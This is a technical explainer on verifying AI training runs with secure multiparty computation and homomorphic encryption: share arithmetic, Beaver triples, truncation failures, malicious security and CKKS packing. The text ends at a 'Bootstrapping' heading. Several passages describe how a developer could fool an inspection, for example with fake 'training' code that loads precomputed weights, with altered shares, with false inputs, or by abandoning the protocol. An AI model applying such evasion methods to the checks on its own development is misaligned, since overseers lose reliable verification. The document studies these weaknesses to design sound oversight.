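# Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption for checking AI training runs

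## What inspectors and developers could compute together

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) are cryptographic methods for computing on data that stays hidden. With MPC, several parties compute a result from inputs that each keeps secret. With HE, one party computes on data that another party has encrypted, without decrypting it. A standard use is to let hospitals or banks train a model on their combined records without showing those records to each other. A newer idea is to use these methods to check how a company trained an AI model when the company will not share its files.

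Suppose a developer claims that it trained a large language model with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, kept certain forbidden documents out of the training text, and followed the training method it declared in advance. An inspector, who might be a regulator, a rival state under a treaty, or a hired auditor, wants to check these claims. Signatories of the White House's AI accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), though to monitor model safety and not to examine a training run.

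The developer has reasons to refuse a full search. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, says a monitoring system must not leak the model itself, the training data or the hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure). The inspector also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A developer who sees the test in advance can also train the model to pass it. The problem is worse between states, because each side believes that the openness needed to show compliance makes it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff.

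### The parts of a training run

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic plus a very long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. The text arrives as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. One training step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of text, following a selection rule that the developer has fixed.
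2. In the forward pass, the program multiplies the numbers that stand for the tokens by the weights, layer after layer, with simple non-linear functions in between. The result is a probability for every possible next token, at every position in the text.
3. The program compares those probabilities with the real text. The loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the token that actually came next: a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and certainty gives 0. The loss of the batch is the average.
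4. In the backward pass, the program works through the layers in reverse and finds the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight moved.
5. An optimizer updates the weights. In its simplest form the rule is $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small number that the developer chooses. Most optimizers also carry running averages of past gradients from step to step, and these make up the optimizer state.

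A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times, and the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) groups the whole record into a "training transcript" of data, method and weights. The method can include many details. For example, the declared specification in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) consists of the architecture, loss function, optimizer, set of weights that training may change, batch-selection procedure and update rule.

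The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In the forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. That gives the usual rule of thumb

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

with $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. If the developer in the example trained $10^{12}$ weights on $10^{13}$ tokens, it used about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and stayed under the cap. (Some models use only part of their weights on each token, and for those $N$ counts only the part in use.)

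An inspector could check everything at once by rerunning the training from the transcript and seeing whether it produces the same weights, but this exposes all of the developer's secrets. It is also too expensive to do routinely. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* notes that a government doing so would have to spend as much on compute for audits as all AI developers combined. The proposals are therefore for checking narrower facts.

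### What governance proposals want checked

Shavit's early list of properties that an inspector could establish by monitoring training includes total compute, properties of the data (such as whether the text contains code for cyberattacks), properties of the hyperparameters (such as the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning), and the finished model's scores on capability benchmarks. Rules can also combine these properties. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on writing code must score below Y on benchmark Z.

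Total compute gets the most attention, partly because laws such as the EU AI Act already use it as a rough proxy for risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a compute threshold among its three example goals. Another is the authenticity of evaluations, which includes showing that the model under test is the one the developer trained or deployed. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) contrasts limits on training with letting monitored chips run only permitted, finished models. According to Lui, checking training is arguably harder, but it lets some training continue.

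Some recent proposals cover a whole company instead of a single run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors verifying the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch a database for such a report that would record the chip type, chip-hours, model, data and user for each workload.

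The most demanding item to check is whether the developer followed its declared method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It also warns that a developer could submit "training" code that does no training and instead overwrites the weights with values worked out beforehand and hidden in the data. The re-run would match perfectly, so a person or program has to examine the code as well as re-run it.

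Each of these checks draws on different secrets:

| Claim to check | Developer's secret inputs | Inspector's secret inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute is below a cap | Numbers of weights and tokens, or chip-hour logs | Usually none, since the cap is public |
| The training text contains no forbidden documents | The text, or a fingerprint of each document | The forbidden documents, or their fingerprints |
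| Reinforcement learning took up no more than a set share of steps | Hyperparameters and schedule | None |
| The declared method produced the weights | Checkpoints, optimizer state, batches, training code | The choice of steps to recheck, until the developer can no longer alter its record |
| Capability is below a threshold | Final weights | Test questions and answers |
| The tested model is the trained model | Weights, or a fingerprint of them | None |
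| Research took up no more than a set share of company compute | Workload logs | None |

The checks in the table differ enormously in how much data they involve. Checking the compute claim requires comparing two numbers, while checking the method may involve a trillion weights, their optimizer state and the text of every step under review. Shavit dismissed cryptographic methods in 2023 because their efficiency penalties were too large for cutting-edge training. That objection concerns cryptography at the scale of a whole run, and several checks in the table are far smaller.

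### MPC, HE and their two neighbours

In MPC, each of $n$ parties holds a private input $x_i$, and together they compute an agreed function $f(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. The protocol reveals nothing about the inputs "beyond what the output itself implies" (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). During the computation, each party holds its own input and secret shares, which are random-looking pieces of the other parties' numbers that disclose a number only when combined. The messages it sees also look random, and at the end it learns the output. For the compute claim, the output could be a single bit, "below the cap" or "not below".

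The outputs can reveal private information even if the cryptography is never broken. An inspector who may repeat the comparison with caps of its own choosing can halve the remaining range each time and soon learn the developer's total to several digits. The parties therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as their form. Both parties also know $f$, so if $f$ is a training step, the inspector ordinarily learns the architecture unless the parties do extra work to make the design another secret input.

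With HE, the owner of some data encrypts it under its own key, and another party computes on the ciphertexts without the key. That party can turn the ciphertexts of two numbers $a$ and $b$ into ciphertexts of $a+b$ and $a \times b$, and can build longer computations out of these operations. A scheme is "fully" homomorphic if it sets no limit on the length of these computations. In a capability check, the inspector would send the developer encrypted test questions and answers. The developer would run the model, with its weights unencrypted, on ciphertexts it cannot read and return an encrypted score that only the inspector can decrypt. The roles can also be reversed, with the developer encrypting its weights and the inspector computing on them. But then the developer holds the key and reads the result first, which is a problem if the result shows a violation.

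The security of HE schemes in use depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. ynet's *ה-AI מאיים על ההצפנה של האינטרנט* reports on four theoretical papers from Anthropic about a new line of attack against lattice cryptography. Anthropic said the results had no practical effect on present-day systems but lowered long-term confidence in them. The article covers the new public-key standards, not HE, so it is unclear how far the results apply to HE.

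In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover shows a verifier that a statement about the prover's secret data is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights (a short value, often a hash, that ties the developer to those weights without disclosing them) and later prove that a given output came from them. The prover must hold every secret input unencrypted, so this method suits a claim about the developer's own logs but not a test whose questions the developer must not see. Allen and colleagues name MPC as the tool for that kind of test. Anyone can check a proof later, whereas an ordinary MPC protocol produces nothing that would convince an outsider. In hybrid schemes, several parties jointly produce a proof without any of them holding all of the secret data.

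A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. The chip shields the computation from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which program ran. Both sides can read the program beforehand, load their secrets and receive only the result. OpenMined (a nonprofit), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of two-sided check, which Harack cites as proof that private verification already works. Allen and colleagues give an overhead below 7% for running a language model of 8 billion weights on Nvidia's version. But both sides must trust the chip and its manufacturer. Server enclaves guard against hostile software, but their designers gave up some resistance to physical attack to gain speed, so someone with a probe on the memory wiring can exploit patterns in the encrypted data. In an inspection, the party with a reason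 to attack the chip may well own the building that houses it. Harack thinks such hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined great power.

### Protection against a party that cheats

Cryptographers define a protocol's security against a particular kind of adversary. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol but tries to infer secrets from what it sees, while a malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025) makes the same distinction for attacks on machine-learning systems in general.

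Semi-honest security is a poor fit for an inspection, which is meant to find out whether one party has broken the rules. It suits parties such as hospitals that want the right answer and only need to keep patient records private. Suppose an MPC protocol measures the hidden model's loss on the inspector's secret text, and the two sides hold shares that add up to the true value, 1.8. If the developer adds 0.7 to its share before the final exchange, the inspector reads 2.5 and takes the model to be weaker than it is. A protocol with only semi-honest security need not include a step that catches this. Malicious security requires checks that expose the altered share, after which the honest side stops. The developer also needs this stronger guarantee, because an inspector who deviates from a semi-honest protocol may be able to extract parts of the weights.

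Shavit treats the developer as a "covert adversary", between semi-honest and malicious, who will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. A protocol that catches cheating with high probability may be enough to deter such a developer, provided that getting caught has serious consequences.

### Secrecy, correctness and true inputs

Even malicious security does not guarantee that the inputs are true, though the word "secure" may suggest otherwise. Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, computational integrity (the program that ran is the one the operator claims) and data integrity (the data came from the right source). For a training inspection, the corresponding questions are whether the computation stayed secret, whether the parties carried it out correctly, and whether the inputs were true.

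Basic HE provides only secrecy. The developer could still run the inspector's test on a smaller, weaker model and return that score. MPC with malicious security also ensures correctness, as does a zero-knowledge proof when the developer holds all the secrets. An enclave does the same as long as the chip resists attack.

None of these methods shows on its own that the inputs were true. If a developer used $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP but enters $6 \times 10^{25}$, the protocol keeps the false number secret, compares it correctly with the cap and outputs "below". Even a protocol that meets the formal definition of malicious security allows this, because the definition lets a party choose any input. Commitments prevent a developer from swapping one record for another later, but the developer could still have committed to a false record. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that inspected hardware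 in the data center produce the commitments while the computation is running.

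## How a training step runs on secret-shared numbers

MPC systems for neural networks break training down into additions, multiplications and comparisons of secret-shared integers. Additions need no communication between the parties, multiplications take a short exchange of messages, and comparisons take a much longer one. These exchanges account for most of the overhead of training under MPC.

### Adding and multiplying shares

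Suppose the developer holds a number $x$ and wants to compute on it with the inspector without disclosing it. The usual scheme works in the ring of integers modulo $2^{64}$, where numbers wrap round to zero after $2^{64}-1$, as in 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The developer picks a random ring element $r$, keeps it as its own share and sends $x - r$ to the inspector, so the two shares add up to $x$. Since $r$ is equally likely to be any element, so is $x - r$, and the inspector learns nothing about $x$ from it.

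To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares of them. To multiply a shared number by a public one, each party multiplies its own share by the public number. Cryptographers call these operations local because the parties don't need to exchange messages.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product $(x_0+x_1)(y_0+y_1)$ contains the terms $x_0y_1$ and $x_1y_0$, and neither party can work these out alone. In 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver found a way round this. The parties start with shares of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and $c = ab$. This is a Beaver triple. They then exchange their shares of $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, so that both parties know $d$ and $e$ (cryptographers say they "open" these values), and use the identity

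$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e.$$

On the right-hand side, $a$, $b$ and $c$ appear only on their own or multiplied by known numbers, so each party can compute its share of the answer locally. Take $x=6$, $y=7$ and the triple $(2, 3, 6)$. The parties open $d=4$ and $e=4$, and the sum is $6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42$. Here is the same calculation with actual shares, in a ring of 100 elements to keep the numbers short:

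| | Developer's share | Inspector's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| $y$ | 40 | 67 | 7 |
| $a$ | 90 | 12 | 2 |
| $b$ | 55 | 48 | 3 |
| $c$ | 31 | 75 | 6 |
| $d = x - a$, opened | 91 | 13 | 4 |
| $e = y - b$, opened | 85 | 19 | 4 |
| $xy$ | 27 | 15 | 42 |

Only one party, here the developer, adds the $de$ term. The opened values reveal nothing because $a$ and $b$ are random and neither party knows them. *ORQ* (2025) compares a triple to a one-time pad, which is safe to use only once. If the parties masked a second number $x'$ with the same $a$, both would know $x-a$ and $x'-a$, and could subtract them to get $x-x'$.

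Each party sends two 64-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, per multiplication. A neural network would require far too much traffic if every multiplication needed its own triple, but the identity also holds for matrices. To multiply $X$ by $Y$, the parties use random matrices $A$ and $B$ with $C = AB$, and open $X - A$ and $Y - B$. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but each party sends only two million numbers. The traffic grows with the size of the matrices, although each party's local work still grows with the number of multiplications.

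### Fixed-point numbers and failed truncations

Weights and gradients are fractions, but the ring only has integers. A common choice is to store $x$ as $x \cdot 2^{16}$, rounded down, which keeps 16 fractional bits. For example, 1.5 becomes 98,304. Multiplying two such integers gives a result with 32 fractional bits, so the parties have to divide by $2^{16}$ after each multiplication. This step, called truncation, is awkward because neither party holds the number to be divided.

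In *SecureML*, Mohassel and Zhang (2017) presented the first privacy-preserving system for training neural networks, and later papers credit them with a shortcut in which each party truncates its own share. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives the rule for dropping $f$ bits in a ring of size $2^\ell$. The first party divides its share by $2^f$ and rounds down. The second party subtracts its share from $2^\ell$, divides by $2^f$, rounds down, and subtracts the result from $2^\ell$.

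This needs no messages and is normally right to within one unit in the last place. But it relies on the way the shares usually add up. Two random shares of a small positive number nearly always sum to that number plus one full turn of the ring, and the rule corrects for the turn. Occasionally they sum to the number with no turn, and the correction then puts the result out by about $2^{32}$, or four billion. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, estimate the chance of this, for a product whose true value is $x$, as

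$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \approx \frac{|x| \cdot 2^{2f}}{2^{63}} = |x| \cdot 2^{-31}$$

with 64-bit shares and $f = 16$.

For a product near 1, that is one failure in two billion. But a training step truncates millions of values, and some are large. In the upper layers of RoBERTa-large, a published language model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned, some values reach about 1,500 before layer normalization squares them. By the formula, such a square would fail about once in a thousand times, so Xie and colleagues shrink the values first to make failures less likely. Extra precision makes failures more common. *Spin* (2024) puts the probability at $2^{-11}$, about one in 2,000, with 26 fractional bits. Failures became a problem in a genome analysis with over 7 billion secure multiplications, described in *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020), and the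 researchers cut precision to between 10 and 12 fractional bits.

When a trained model is merely answering questions, a failure spoils one answer. In training it can get into the optimizer state. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2,$$

and moves the weight by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Xie and colleagues found that a failure typically produces gradient entries of around $10^7$, where normal entries are around 1 or smaller. Even in exact arithmetic, a spike like this would stay in $v$ for thousands of steps and all but freeze the weight. In 64-bit fixed point its square does not even fit in the ring. When they left the 38 corrupted steps in one of their runs, accuracy on a two-way classification task ended at 52.7%, close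 to guessing, compared with 65.7% when they dropped them.

The remedy is to compare every gradient entry with 10 and combine the results into one secret bit, which is 0 if any entry is too large. Multiplying the update by this bit cancels a corrupted step without revealing the cancellation to either party. Between a tenth and a half of all steps were cancelled, depending on the task, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Cancelling steps works for training a model but not for inspecting one, because an inspector who wants to recheck a particular step cannot skip it. The parties would have to repeat the step with fresh shares or use an exact truncation protocol, which adds messages to every multiplication.

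### Comparing secret numbers

Training also needs comparisons, such as finding the largest number in a row or deciding which formula applies to an input. Comparing two numbers means finding the sign of their difference. The sign is the top bit of the sum of the two parties' shares of the difference. That bit depends on the carries from all the lower bits, so neither party can read it from its own share.

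The parties therefore switch to Boolean sharing, where each bit of a number is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two random-looking bits, one per party. They can compute XOR without exchanging messages, but each AND uses up a one-bit Beaver triple. The parties add their two arithmetic shares with a Boolean circuit, take the top bit of the result and convert it back to an arithmetic share. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that this takes $\log_2 \ell + 1$ rounds of messages, which is seven for 64-bit numbers, and 3,456 bits (432 bytes) of communication, compared with 16 bytes for a multiplication. Xie and colleagues also report 432 bytes per party, which they reduce to 192 or 88 by comparing shares shortened to 32 or 16 bits when an approximate answer is enough.

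Comparison can also use oblivious transfer (OT). In its basic form, a sender offers two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver picked, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. *Interflow* (Totonchi Asl, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that splits both numbers into digits. For each digit of its own number, the sender prepares a masked result for each possible value of the receiver's matching digit. The receiver uses OT to pick the result for its actual digit, and the parties combine the digit results with secure ANDs.

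A garbled circuit evaluates a whole function at once. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's truth table so that a pair of input labels decrypts only the matching output label. The other party gets the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer and evaluates the circuit without knowing what the labels mean. This takes very few rounds but a lot of data, since each bit becomes a 128-bit label. *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) measured 25 protocols on common tasks, and garbled circuits had the lowest latency for comparisons among the semi-honest protocols in their class. On a slow link, however, a three-party protocol with malicious security was faster.

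Function secret sharing reduces the traffic further. Before the computation, a dealer picks a random mask $r$ and splits the function "is $u - r$ negative?" into two keys, neither of which reveals $r$. The parties later open $u = x + r$, and each evaluates its key on $u$ locally to get a share of the answer. The comparison takes one round and a few bytes of communication, but the parties must store a fresh pair of keys for every comparison and do more local computation. SIGMA, a 2024 system for running GPT models privately, is built on this method.

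### One step, from the batch to the new weights

Xie and colleagues ran an entire training step on secret shares. One party owned the training examples, and the other owned an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. The larger model was RoBERTa-large, whose weights were public, and the parties trained adapters in the last 8 of its 24 layers.

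The data owner ran the first 16 layers on its own, in the clear, and secret-shared the result. In the remaining layers, multiplying by base weights was local. The products of two secrets, which occur in the attention mechanism and the adapter, used triples. But the nonlinear functions took far more traffic than either:

- Softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The parties find the largest score by pairwise comparisons, subtract it, exponentiate, and divide by the sum.
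- GELU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, with a smooth curve between. The parties evaluate a polynomial for the curve and use two comparisons to decide whether it applies.
- Layer normalization rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, which requires squares and an inverse square root.

The parties have to build exponentials, division and square roots from multiplications and comparisons, whereas ordinary processors have instructions or library routines for them. By default, *CrypTen* (2021), the framework under both VeilTune and SecP-Tuning, computes an exponential with eight successive squarings. For a reciprocal, it uses ten rounds of Newton's method, each with two multiplications that must be done in sequence. With CrypTen's standard operators, matrix products made up only 9% of the traffic in a training step.

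The backward pass starts with the gradient of the loss at the output. For softmax, this is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which the parties can compute locally. They then propagate the gradient back through the public weights, also locally. At each nonlinear function, they multiply it by values saved from the forward pass, which uses triples but no new comparisons. Once they have squared the gradient, they can update Adam's averages with only local scaling and addition. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ is slow because $v$ varies so widely that the parties must compare each entry with 41 powers of two to find its scale before starting Newton's method.

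With operators designed for training, the traffic for one step on 32 short film-review sentences was as follows:

| Stage | Done locally | Needs messages | GB per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, forward | Products with public weights | Products of two secrets | 0.7 |
| Softmax | Subtractions, sums | Maximum, exponentials, division | 3.1 |
| GELU | Scaling, sums | Comparisons, polynomial | 15.3 |
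| Layer normalization | Means | Squares, inverse square root | 0.6 |
| Backward pass | Loss gradient, products with public weights | Products with saved secret values | 2.9 |
| Adam and skipping | Averages, public constants | Squares, inverse square root, range checks | 3.3 |

The whole step came to 25.9 GB.

### Rounds, bandwidth and latency

In each round, the parties exchange messages and wait for them to arrive before continuing. A computation therefore takes roughly the number of rounds times the network delay, plus the time to move the data and compute locally. A million independent multiplications can share one round, so a wider layer adds traffic but no rounds. A deeper network or a longer chain of Newton steps adds more traffic and more rounds.

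Without the optimizer, the step in the table took 1,208 rounds. On a simulated long-distance link, with a round trip of 40 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 200 megabits per second, waiting for these rounds would take about 48 seconds, but the whole step took 588 seconds, so bandwidth mattered far more than delay. On a local network at 3 gigabits per second, the step took about a minute even with the optimizer, so an inspector who wants to recheck training steps this way should put a server next to the developer's cluster. A single comparison sends so little data that network delay accounts for nearly all of its time, which is under a third of a second even over the long-distance link.

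### When the weights are secret too

The weights are the main thing a frontier developer needs to protect. If they are secret, every product with a weight matrix needs a triple, and the parties must open a masked copy of the matrix. RoBERTa-large has about 300 million weights in its 24 layers, so opening each matrix once would add about 2.4 GB to what each party sends. The matrices change at every step, so the parties must mask them again each time.

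*SecP-Tuning* measured full fine-tuning of this model with secret weights, on inputs of 512 tokens. The forward pass took 260 GB, the backward pass 691 GB and the optimizer 19 GB. The adapter step took only 25.9 GB, but secret weights explain only part of the difference. The inputs were also much longer, all 24 layers ran under MPC, and CrypTen's default backward pass was much less efficient than one designed for the purpose. The forward pass took about a hundred times the 2.4 GB needed to open the weights, so the nonlinear functions still dominate in a model of this size.

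The optimizer is probably a bigger problem. The adapter in Xie and colleagues' experiment has about 131,000 weights, and updating them took 3.3 GB, or about 25 kilobytes per weight per step. The 19 GB in *SecP-Tuning* is only about 54 bytes per weight. That is too little for Adam's square root and division as Xie and colleagues compute them, so the two figures are probably for different calculations. An inspection that has to reproduce Adam on every weight should plan for closer to 25 kilobytes per weight per step until someone publishes a more efficient method.

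### Catching a party that alters its shares

Both fine-tuning experiments assumed semi-honest parties. Neither protocol would detect the developer in the earlier example adding 0.7 to its share of the loss.

The SPDZ family of protocols (pronounced "speeds") prevents this with authentication codes. The parties hold shares of a secret key $\alpha$ that neither of them knows, and for every shared value $x$ they also hold shares of its code, $\alpha x$. A party that cheats by adding $\delta$ to $x$ must also add $\alpha\delta$ to the code, and can only guess $\alpha\delta$. Before accepting a result, the parties check the opened values against their codes.

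The codes work well when the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. In a ring modulo $2^{64}$, a cheating party can choose $\delta = 2^{63}$. Then $\alpha\delta$ is 0 if $\alpha$ is even and $2^{63}$ if it is odd, so a guess at $\alpha\delta$ succeeds half the time. SPDZ2k, the variant for rings, fixes this by making every number longer. An incorrect triple would also corrupt a result while leaving its code valid, so the parties use up some of their triples to test the others, a step called sacrifice.

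Malicious security also rules out some of the shortcuts behind the semi-honest figures. When a party truncates its share locally, the share no longer matches its authentication code, so SecureML's communication-free truncation no longer works. According to De Viti and colleagues, the most efficient way of converting between arithmetic and Boolean shares is safe only against semi-honest parties. The replacement uses edaBits, random numbers that the parties must prepare in advance and hold in both forms.

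Estimates of the total overhead differ. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) reports that training takes about 2 times as long as with semi-honest schemes on a local network and 2.5 times as long on a long-distance one. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the gap between protocols of this type and those with weaker guarantees at an order of magnitude. The higher figure is safer for planning an inspection because the 2020 comparison was with SecureNN, a three-party system, while a developer and an inspector on their own would probably start from a less demanding two-party semi-honest protocol.

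Authentication codes also cannot force a party to finish the protocol. De Viti and colleagues note that no protocol can guarantee that the output is delivered when a majority of parties may be corrupt, and the same limit applies to two-party protocols if one party may cheat. A developer who sees an unwelcome result first could disconnect before the inspector receives it, so the inspection agreement needs a rule for how to treat abandoned runs.

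### Who supplies the triples?

The traffic figures for both fine-tuning systems assume that a dealer hands out the triples and colludes with neither side. The dealer never sees the weights, but it knows every mask. If it passes the masks to the inspector, the inspector can add each mask $a$ to the opened value $x - a$ and recover every weight. A company and its domestic regulator might find a dealer they both trust, but two rival states probably would not.

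They can make the triples themselves by oblivious transfer. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) gives the steps for a triple of single bits. Each party $i$ picks random bits $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the two need shares of

$$(a_1 \oplus a_2)(b_1 \oplus b_2) = a_1b_1 \oplus a_2b_2 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1.$$

Party 1 can compute $a_1b_1$ alone, and party 2 can compute $a_2b_2$ alone. To share $a_1b_2$, party 1 picks a random bit $r_1$ and offers the messages $r_1$ and $r_1 \oplus a_1$. Party 2 uses $b_2$ to choose between them and receives $r_1 \oplus a_1b_2$. Party 1's $r_1$ and party 2's message are now shares of $a_1b_2$. The parties swap roles to share $a_2b_1$.

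Triples of large numbers take many such transfers. *FESC* (2026), a paper on running a language model privately, estimates that this method takes about 300 bytes per triple. For an input of 128 tokens, that adds up to 8.4 GB, about nine times the 0.92 GB needed with a dealer. In the adapter experiment, the dealer's material for one step was 6.8 GB. If the same ratio held there, the parties would exchange about 60 GB to replace the dealer, more than twice the traffic of the step itself. Malicious security would add to that total. The parties can generate the triples before the inspection begins, but they have to store them and can use each one only once.

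Homomorphic encryption can also produce the missing products. One party encrypts its random number and sends it to the other, which multiplies it by its own and adds a mask before returning it. The original SPDZ uses homomorphic encryption in its preparatory phase. A later version, MASCOT, switched to oblivious transfer, and Overdrive went back to homomorphic encryption in a more efficient form. In De Viti and colleagues' tests, LowGear, an Overdrive protocol, was the fastest at matrix multiplication among those that tolerate a malicious majority. Since matrix products take up most of the arithmetic in a training step, LowGear is a natural starting point for two states with no common dealer.

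Newer methods replace most of the traffic with local computation by having the parties exchange short seeds and expand them into large amounts of matching randomness. Totonchi Asl and colleagues measured this for an image classifier, ResNet-50, under semi-honest security. Pausing to make more randomness took 4% of the running time on an ordinary server and 21.7% on a small embedded device. This expansion produces oblivious transfers, which suit comparisons. A method that expands short keys directly into triples exists in theory. *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) calls it the most promising way to cut communication, but leaves efficient constructions for its own setting to future work.

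Adding a third computing party removes the need for triples. Each party holds two of three shares, and for each multiplication the parties send three ring elements in total, or 24 bytes, according to *Quantum-Enhanced Processing with Tensor-Network Frontends for Privacy-Aware Federated Medical Diagnosis* (2026). *Adam in Private* (2021) runs Adam and softmax this way and includes a version that detects cheating. But such arrangements are secure only if no two parties collude, as *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Rival states that cannot agree on a dealer would have to agree on a third party instead, and if that party colluded with the inspector, the two could reconstruct the weights.

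## How a training step runs under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs no dealer and very little network traffic, because one party does all the computing. But every operation takes far longer than it would on unencrypted data, and only a limited number of multiplications can be done in sequence before a ciphertext needs a refresh, which itself takes a lot of computation.

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme published in 2017 and named after its four inventors' initials. It does approximate arithmetic on long vectors of real numbers. Its operations are addition, multiplication and rotation (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*), so the computing party has to build every part of a training step from these.

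### Packing, noise and levels

CKKS encodes a vector as a polynomial with $N$ integer coefficients, where $N$ is a power of two, usually between $2^{12}$ and $2^{16}$. The polynomial holds up to $N/2$ real numbers in positions called slots. Multiplying two of these polynomials multiplies their numbers slot by slot, so with $N = 2^{13}$, one multiplication of two ciphertexts multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers.

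To encrypt a polynomial $m$ under a secret key $s$, the owner picks a random polynomial $a$ and a small random error $e$, and computes

$$b = as + m + e \pmod q.$$

The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. Anyone who has $s$ can subtract $as$ from $b$ to get $m + e$, but $b$ looks random to everyone else. The error $e$ stays in the decrypted answer, so the owner multiplies its numbers by a large scale, such as $2^{40}$, before encrypting them. The error then affects only the last few digits.

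The computing party adds two ciphertexts by adding their parts. Multiplying them produces a term in $s^2$ and a third part, which the computing party removes with an evaluation key that the key owner published in advance. This step, called key switching, is slow.

The product also includes the scale factor twice, so the computing party divides by it once, much as the parties in MPC truncate after a multiplication. The division avoids MPC's occasional huge errors, but it shrinks the modulus $q$ by the same factor. A fresh ciphertext has a modulus large enough for a fixed number of divisions. The number remaining is the ciphertext's level, and each multiplication lowers it by one.

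Additions and multiplications act on each slot separately. To combine numbers from different slots, the computing party rotates the vector, shifting every number by a chosen number of places and wrapping around at the ends. Rotations also need key switching but use no levels.

### A dot product and an activation

Take a single neuron with inputs $x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3)$ and weights $w = (1, 0.5, -1, 2)$. It computes the dot product $z$ of the two and applies an activation function. Near zero, the GELU function is close to $0.4z^2 + 0.5z$, which equals $z(0.4z + 0.5)$. If the inputs fill a four-slot ciphertext at level 10, the calculation runs as follows:

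| Operation | Slots afterwards | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $w$ | 0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.6 | 9 |
| Rotate by two places and add | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 | 9 |
| Rotate by one place and add | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 9 |
| Multiply by 0.4 and add 0.5 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 8 |
| Multiply by $z$ | 0.774, 0.774, 0.774, 0.774 | 7 |

Computing the neuron takes three multiplications and two rotations, and uses three levels. The result is 0.774, compared with 0.734 for exact GELU. Each rotation doubles the number of slots included in the sum, so 4,096 inputs would need 12 rotations but still only three levels. The last multiplication needs key switching because it is between two ciphertexts, while the first needs it only if the weights are encrypted too.

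Doing this separately for every row of a weight matrix would waste most of the slots, so systems pack whole matrices. Lim and colleagues describe an encoding that reads a matrix along its diagonals. If a matrix with three rows and four columns holds the numbers 1 to 12 in reading order, the packed order begins 1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10. When both matrices are packed this way, a system can multiply them by rotating the ciphertexts, multiplying them slot by slot and adding the results, which uses a single level.

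Another method puts the corresponding number from each of thousands of texts into one ciphertext, which greatly reduces the number of rotations. It requires many inputs encrypted under one key. Lim and colleagues call this a strong assumption for a service with many separate customers, but an inspector with several thousand test questions can easily meet it.

### Bootstrapping

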